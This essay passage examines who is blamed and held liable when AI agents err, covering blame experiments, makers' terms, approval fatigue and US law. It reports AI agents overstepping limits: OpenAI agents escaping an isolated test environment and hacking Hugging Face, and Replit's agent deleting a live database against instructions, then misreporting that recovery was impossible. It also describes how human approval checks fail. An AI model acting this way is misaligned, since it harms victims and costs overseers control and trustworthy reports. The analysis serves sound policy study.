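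The full-sample results contradict the broader claim. The average effect on the accuracy score was a fall of 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03. The largest fall in that range is a decline of only 8%, so the experiment comes close to ruling out a 16% or 18% decline among managers as a whole.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also leaves out the limit, and adds that participants assigned the AI employee worried more about losing their jobs. In the March draft, however, the experiment had no significant effect on this worry. In the survey, managers whose leaders spoke of AI as a teammate did worry more, but that is a correlation, and such leaders may also be more eager to replace staff.

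Two other accounts also mention this limit on the finding. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, writes that the differences were generally too small to be significant. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers a later version of the paper, from July 2026, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. That version still reports a drop of about 16%, and only for managers whose companies put AI agents on their org charts.

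On this evidence, a company naming its first agent has little reason to expect the name to make its managers much worse at checking the agent's work. There is more reason to worry if the company has already given its agents job titles and places on the org chart, though it would be sensible to wait for a second experiment before treating the 16% figure as settled.

### Whom people blame for what an AI decides

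The words "tool" and "agent" also suggest how much a system decides for itself. In experiments published in 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues found that people judged automated decision-making differently depending on whether it was called an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". The label affected, among other things, how complex they thought it was and how much they trusted it. The experiments examined perceptions of the system, not blame for a failure.

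To study blame directly, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in Britain and the United States a short story in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. In one version, Brown orders the AI to break into the accounts. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses the hacking. In a third, he only talks about his political plans and his need for funds, and the AI decides by itself to seek money and power. In further versions, an AI gives the instruction and a human does the hacking.

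Participants rated the blame of each party separately from 0 to 100, so the two ratings need not add up to 100:

| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the AI to hack the bank | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |
| The AI orders a human to hack the bank | 57.3 | 87.1 |
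| The AI asks for money and a human chooses to hack | 25.9 | 93.9 |

Most of the blame moved to the AI once it chose the harmful act. Letting it also choose the goal made no further difference. People were also harsher on a human than on an AI in the same position. A human who hacked the bank under orders got a rating of 87, while an AI that did the same got 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little freedom to refuse, whereas a human could have said no.

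The fall in Brown's blame rating from 87 to 50 reflects his intentions as well as the AI's independence. In the first story he is a "malicious user" who orders a crime, and in the second he makes a vague but legal request. These ratings may not apply to ordinary office failures, such as a wrong figure in a budget, where nobody intends any harm.

The experiment also varied what the AI did, not what it was called. When nobody knows who decided what, calling a system a "tool" could plausibly shift blame towards the user, and calling it an "agent" could shift blame towards the system, because the words imply different amounts of freedom. But after a serious failure, records may show what the user asked for and what the system did, and those facts should then matter more than the name.

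### Bringing in the developer

A company that sells an agent would presumably prefer people to argue over how much to blame the user and the AI, and to overlook the developer. Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments included the developer in the story. In one version, the developer had found in tests that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests.

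Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, although it was far from the hacking itself. They rated it about as much a cause as Brown when he ordered the crime, and about as much a cause as the AI when the AI chose the crime. Adding the developer lowered Brown's ratings, clearly so when he had only asked for money, but hardly changed the AI's. People do not seem to treat blame as a fixed total, where blaming the AI more means blaming its maker less.

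In these stories, however, the developer was obviously at fault. They do not show that people would blame a careful developer as much, or would think of the developer at all if nobody mentioned one. A manager who says that ALEX-3 made a mistake names neither the company that built the software nor the person who decided to use it.

The last experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a label. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown, the user, had asked only for money, his blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2 for the same actions. The tool scored 79.3 and the model 69.9. When he had ordered the crime, the new description barely reduced his blame. So describing the AI in more detail can make a user look less responsible, at least if the user meant no harm. This comparison is less reliable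 than one within a single experiment because the groups were recruited for separate experiments.

### When an AI teammate makes people take more blame

In some experiments, people took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, although the word "teammate" might be expected to give them an excuse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total. The experiments used stories about two-member teams that processed bank loans and had done something wrong, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. The stories did not reveal which member was at fault.

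In the first experiment, people who imagined working with an AI rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100, compared with 40.8 for those who imagined a human colleague. In a later experiment, participants judged somebody else, and rated that person's responsibility at 64.1 with an AI partner and 55.1 with a human partner. The gap was between 7 and 14 points in every comparison, and it appeared for a minor filing error as well as for serious harm. Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human, which accounted statistically for at least part of the gap. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and all the stories were about bank loans.

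This can be consistent with managers shifting responsibility to ALEX-3, because the two teams made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues, in their main result, compared an AI employee with an AI tool. People could hold an AI teammate less responsible than a person but more responsible than software they had used themselves.

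Wiles and colleagues' human group allows a closer check. Managers whose companies had no AI agents on their org charts kept about 4 percentage points more of the accountability when the draft came from ALEX-3 than when it came from Alex. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but it was not significant. For managers whose companies had AI agents on their org charts, the estimate was about 6 points in the opposite direction. If that reversal is real, people assume by default that the human is in charge, and a company can weaken that assumption by treating its software as staff.

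*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reports the same uncertainty among designers and developers who build products with AI. They were uneasy about language models as teammates because it became unclear who was responsible for an error. Some avoided capable systems when they could not settle who was accountable. The designers and developers were more comfortable with an AI collaborator for brainstorming, where a person would still decide what to do with the ideas.

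### Blame that nobody can collect

Blaming a human subordinate can lead an employer to retrain, demote or dismiss them, but blaming ALEX-3 has none of these effects. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that the company would not give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, but also that a mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The researchers call this an "accountability wedge", a gap between the party people feel is responsible and the parties that can answer for the failure.

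Shifting accountability from managers to an AI can weaken checking before anything goes wrong. Suppose careful review takes $450 worth of a manager's effort and prevents an expected loss of $1,000. If managers weigh the loss by the share of accountability they accept, a manager who accepts 51% counts $510 of it and does the review, while one who accepts 42% counts only $420 and skips it. The company then saves $450 of effort but bears the whole expected loss of $1,000, even though the AI gets a larger share of the blame. Real managers do not calculate like this, and the experiment did not show that the shift in accountability caused the drop in accuracy. But research that Wiles and colleagues cite has found that people examine things more carefully when they expect to answer for their judgement.

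A manager's approval can also become a formality. The researchers borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve a decision, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and initiative. A manager who signs whatever ALEX-3 prepares keeps formal authority but has largely given up real authority. After a costly error, the employer will look for a person to hold responsible and find the manager's signature on the decision.

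That would put the manager in a version of Elish's moral crumple zone, except that this manager could have checked the documents but felt less need to. A court also could not assign the remaining blame to the AI. The Miami jury, for example, assigned no percentage of the fault to Autopilot.

The survey may overstate how much managers blame the software itself. They could assign accountability to themselves, their team, their leaders, the AI system or "other", but the software's maker was not a separate choice. Some who chose "AI system" may have meant the company that sold it. Unlike the software, that company can answer for a failure and pay compensation, although its contract may limit how much. A survey that listed the maker separately would show how much blame managers assign to the software alone.

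People also blame AI for failures outside the office. O'Donnell cites a bomb strike on a girls' school in Iran, which many people blamed on Anthropic's model Claude, although he thinks the evidence points to a series of human errors. When the public blames the AI, the people who chose the target or failed to check it face less pressure to explain themselves.

Wiles recommends putting a person in charge of every agent and making clear in advance that this person will answer for its mistakes. She also recommends minimum standards for review, so that asking a colleague to look again does not replace checking. Neither measure was part of the experiment. Naming an owner would formally assign responsibility, but an owner with 50 agents and ten minutes a day for each would be answerable for work that nobody could check properly.

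## What "supervised" should mean for AI agents

Few AI agents have "supervised" in their names, as Tesla's driving software does, but their makers' help pages and terms of use give users much the same duty to watch the agent and take responsibility for what it does. There is good evidence that people supervise agents badly. In a test by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, 1,053 paid users of its coding agent stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

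### What makers promise and what they ask of users

Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can edit files, use a browser and act through connected apps such as email. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* tells users they can "describe an outcome, step away, and come back to finished work". The product page, *Claude Cowork*, says that add-ons make Claude "a specialist from day one". Neither phrase suggests that the user needs to check much.

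In a separate help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic assigns responsibility to the user: "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf." These actions include messages, purchases and scheduled tasks. On the same page, Anthropic tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should watch for unexpected patterns instead. It also notes that nobody can monitor scheduled tasks in real time, and advises against using them for purchases or anything else that is hard to undo.

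This advice is sensible and franker than most, but it makes users answer for actions that Anthropic does not expect them to check. The list has also grown with the product. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely* had the same sentence about responsibility but did not mention scheduled tasks or Claude's direct control of the user's computer. Anthropic called Cowork a "research preview" then and has since dropped that label for most customers, but the label made no difference to the user's responsibility. Cowork is still in beta on Linux and, on the Team plan, in its web and mobile versions.

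When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told users "you're always in control" (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*). The agent asks permission before consequential actions, and the user can interrupt it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* also describes a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on certain websites. In September 2026, OpenAI changed its terms for its more autonomous agents, called Dots. Users must now give Dots clear instructions, set limits and monitor them, and are liable for their transactions, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*.

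Microsoft's terms for Copilot and Google Cloud's terms for its test products follow the same pattern:

| Product | What the maker offers | What the user must do or accept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Finished work after the user steps away | Responsibility for every action, including scheduled ones |
| ChatGPT agent | Work done by an agent that the user controls | Monitor it, and supervise it directly on certain sites |
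| OpenAI's Dots | Autonomous work | Instruct, limit and monitor them, and answer for their transactions |
| Microsoft Copilot's Actions | Tasks carried out for the user | Sole responsibility for them |
| Google Cloud's test products | Early access, in some cases for business use | Protect themselves and others from the risks |

"Monitor" could mean approving each action beforehand, watching the agent and stopping it if something looks wrong, or inspecting the results afterwards. The difference matters because a user who inspects the results in the evening can move a misfiled document back but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

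Cowork users can choose how closely they supervise Claude. In Manual mode, Claude asks before most actions. In Auto mode, which Anthropic is making the default for most plans, an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those that look risky. In Skip mode, Claude asks about very little and there is no automated check. Claude normally needs permission to delete a file permanently, but that protection does not apply when it controls the user's computer directly. Anthropic does not distinguish between the modes in its sentence about responsibility.

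### How well people check an agent's work

The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the approval system or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

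The 97% approval rate does not necessarily mean that users were careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of 100 requests if only 3 were bad. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they do push back when they can see what the agent intends. Some may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, but the plan still gave them something to judge.

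The test with paid users avoids this problem because the right answer was clear. Partway through each session, a research firm replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They relaxed within one session, faster than the Volvo drivers in the IIHS study, who relaxed over the course of a month.

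Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it missed. Together they would have caught 943, so adding the testers' reviews would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. It says that customers on its business plans who use the check also produce about 25% more code changes. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than a programmer with a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to be easy to recognise. Real users may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better for "the user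 approves each action" to describe a reliable safeguard.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, as graded by a model, appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

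The automated check is good, but it missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. When a company replaces the user's approval with its own check, it takes over most of the supervision, but in Cowork the user remains responsible for whatever the check misses.

### An hour to do five hours of checking

Even a careful person may not have time to supervise an agent. If an agent takes 400 consequential actions a day, such as sending messages and paying bills, and each takes 45 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes five hours. A reviewer with one hour can check 80, so "supervised" describes a fifth of the agent's work.

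If an agent takes *n* actions, each check takes *t* seconds and the reviewer has *T* seconds, the reviewer can check a share *T*/(*nt*) of the actions, up to 1. If they pick actions at random and recognise a proportion *d* of the harmful ones they check, the share of all harmful actions they catch is, on average, *d* times the share they check.

If four of the 400 actions are harmful, a reviewer with one hour will see 0.8 of them on average. A reviewer who recognises 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, will catch about 2.7% of the harmful actions, or one every nine days. In that time about 35 others will get through.

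More review time helps, but it reduces the time savings that make an agent attractive. If the agent does six hours of human work a day and someone spends five hours checking that work, the company saves one hour. The judges in Munich made a similar point about Google's AI Overviews. A seller who advertises six hours saved and also says that the customer reviews everything is counting the hours spent on review as hours saved.

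A better approach is to reduce the number of actions that need a human. Suppose software limits or an automated check can handle 360 of the 400 and send the other 40 to the reviewer. The reviewer then has 90 seconds for each in the same hour. The slower pace should help with fatigue, and so should having a reason to think any given request might be bad. This only works if the software sends the right 40, so the maker has to measure how often it gets this wrong.

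### Who answers for an agent's acts

American contract law dealt with automated agents long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one.

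Suppose someone asks an agent to buy 10 chairs at $80 each, and it orders 100. The bill is $8,000 instead of $800. The buyer cannot escape the contract just by saying that no human saw the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's drafters treated such a program as a tool and thought that whoever uses a tool should normally answer for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the Act's definition of "electronic agent".

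Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program undo the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return any goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. This protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page. The shop cannot remove the protection in its terms.

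The section helps much less if the shopper's own agent makes the error, because it covers errors "made by the individual". A court would then probably apply the ordinary law of mistake, and the shopper might still succeed if, for example, the shop had reason to know the order was wrong. Even if a court extended section 10 to agents, it might not help, because most shops have a confirmation page, and an agent that clicks "confirm" without consulting anyone has used up the opportunity to correct the order.

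UETA settles whether the shopper owes the shop money, but not whether the agent's maker owes the shopper any. That depends mostly on the maker's terms and on consumer and product liability law.

When an agent harms someone, rather than making a bad purchase, California's Assembly Bill 316 may apply. Since January 2026, the law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This prevents companies from making victims seek compensation from a party that cannot pay, as Air Canada tried to do in the Moffatt case when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity.

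Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. If an agent deletes a supplier's files and causes a loss of $100,000, the maker and the customer can't blame the agent, but they can blame each other. The maker can point to the terms in which the customer agreed to monitor the agent. A manager therefore could not leave the blame with ALEX-3, the "AI employee" in the experiment on managers, but ALEX-3's maker could still blame the manager.

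In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is bound by contracts its human representatives sign and is liable for what its writers publish. If it could avoid those duties by using software, it would have a reason to replace people with software even when the software did worse work. They accept that some AI lawyers and doctors would then be unprofitable, but think that a business that won't stand by its agents' statements does not deserve customers.

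Their argument is strongest when a company uses an agent to deal with outsiders. Air Canada chose to use a chatbot, could test it and benefited from it, while Moffatt could do nothing to improve it. The argument is less clear for a private person who shops with someone else's agent, because that person has in one sense deployed the agent but can't inspect it. Schneier and Sanders seem to see this difficulty, since they discuss Visa and OpenAI's plan for agents that make purchases and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for those the customer doesn't want. By their reasoning about incentives, the loss should fall on whichever party can make such purchases rarer, which will often be the company that runs the agent.

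### Agents that break into computers

The user's duty to supervise is irrelevant when the agent's maker is running it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a large group of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a testing environment meant to be isolated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

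Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why a prosecution would still be difficult. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not use that law as it stands.

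Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees. He told Johnson that the first company this happened to could say it did not know its agents could hack, but that after several incidents no company can still say that. This seems a better argument for negligence than for a crime, because a company can know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one.

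Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law. Reports from early October 2026 differ on whether they had introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley described the principle as liability for makers who design an agent recklessly and for users who deploy one recklessly.

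*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the bill, describes different liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is easier to prove than knowledge, so in this respect the bill is stricter on developers than on operators. Developers' own terms do the opposite, placing nearly all responsibility on the user.

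Much would depend on which safeguards a court considers reasonable. A maker might point out that its agent asks a human for approval. The other side could then cite Anthropic's test, which suggests that an approval button alone stops few dangerous commands.

Ohm would go further than the bill. He proposed letting victims of such attacks sue both developers and deployers under the hacking law, and holding both strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths. If developers were strictly liable, their descriptions of the user's duties would matter much less. Ohm also thinks existing law on deceptive trade practices and ordinary injury claims could cover some of these cases.

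Other bills in Congress deal with related problems. *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), sponsored by Senator Dick Durbin, has separate sections on developer and deployer liability, and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) drafted a bill for a registry of trusted agents. Registered agents would have to act in the user's best interest and show websites that they have valid authorisation. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), a House bill would set standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and find out who is behind them. Victims need that information before any liability rule can help them.

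### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

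Many headlines blamed the AI, which had produced a confession that it had "panicked". That text is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of the cause. Lemkin blamed Replit as well, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame. He called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible and promised Lemkin a refund.

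Replit therefore paid for the refund and the repairs to its product, and Lemkin bore the loss of his time. No court divided the fault. If the data had been unrecoverable, a refund would have covered little of the loss. If rebuilding the records had taken 200 hours at $50 an hour, for example, Lemkin would have lost $10,000, far more than most people pay for a few weeks of a coding agent. A customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer for an apology.

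Lemkin was a better supervisor than most companies can expect, since he was following the work closely and had given a clear instruction. But he had given it in the chat, where the agent could fail to follow it, and he learned of the deletion only afterward. Replit's main remedy was to separate the development database from the live one, so the agent could no longer reach live data while building an app. Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. A safer design likewise takes priority over a warning under the Third Restatement.

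### What an accurate label would say

A buyer can't tell from "supervised" or "you're in control" whether one person can do the supervising. An accurate label would state which actions the agent may take, which checks a person must make, how much time and what tools those checks need, what the person can undo and who pays if the agent causes a loss. For an invented agent that pays a company's invoices, it might read like this:

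| The label states | Example |
|---|---|
| Actions allowed | Pays approved suppliers up to $500 per invoice. Cannot add suppliers or change bank details. |
| Checks required | A person approves every payment over $200, usually about 30 a day. |
| Time and tools | About 25 minutes a day. Each request shows the invoice, the order and the supplier's bank details. |
| Power to undo | The customer can cancel a payment for 24 hours. Nobody can recall a message to a supplier. |
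| Who bears the loss | The seller repays payments outside these limits. The customer bears payments that its staff approved with correct information on the screen. |

A reviewer who approves 30 invoices in 25 minutes has 50 seconds for each, and a buyer can test that pace before signing. If the agent later handles ten times as many invoices, the same check will take more than four hours a day, and the seller should have to disclose this. The FDA already takes review time into account for software that advises doctors.

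The maker should also publish how well the checks work. A customer who reads "A person approves every payment over $200" learns who clicks the button, but not how many bad payments that person catches. A test like Anthropic's, with planted errors and the maker's real approval screen, would measure that. The maker would need to repeat the test after long sessions, when the testers did worst.

Naming who bears the loss is the part companies are least likely to accept. An agent can make a great many mistakes quickly, and a seller may not be able to insure against all of them. A seller could reasonably cap what it repays, exclude customers who switch off the checks, or charge more for better cover. Customers could then compare what sellers promise, which they cannot do when every seller writes that the user is responsible.

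One objection is that nobody will read such a label. George McGee never read his Tesla's manual, and people who barely look at approval requests are unlikely to study a table about approvals. A long label could even help the seller, who could say after a failure that it had disclosed everything.

But a label can work even if some users don't read it, because it also binds the seller. If the seller states that the agent can't change bank details and the agent changes them, a customer can complain that the seller broke a promise, and the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive. The seller can't easily reply that the customer should have been watching. A large customer's lawyers and insurers will read the label even if its staff don't, and journalists and rival companies can test it. The most useful limits also work for people who never read the label, since an agent without access to bank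 details can't change them, however inattentive its supervisor is.

The seller would still write the label and might try to shift all responsibility to the customer by requiring a person to check all 400 actions. But it would then have to print "five hours a day" beside that requirement. Buyers could see how much time supervising the product takes, and a court could compare the figure with an advertisement that told users to step away.
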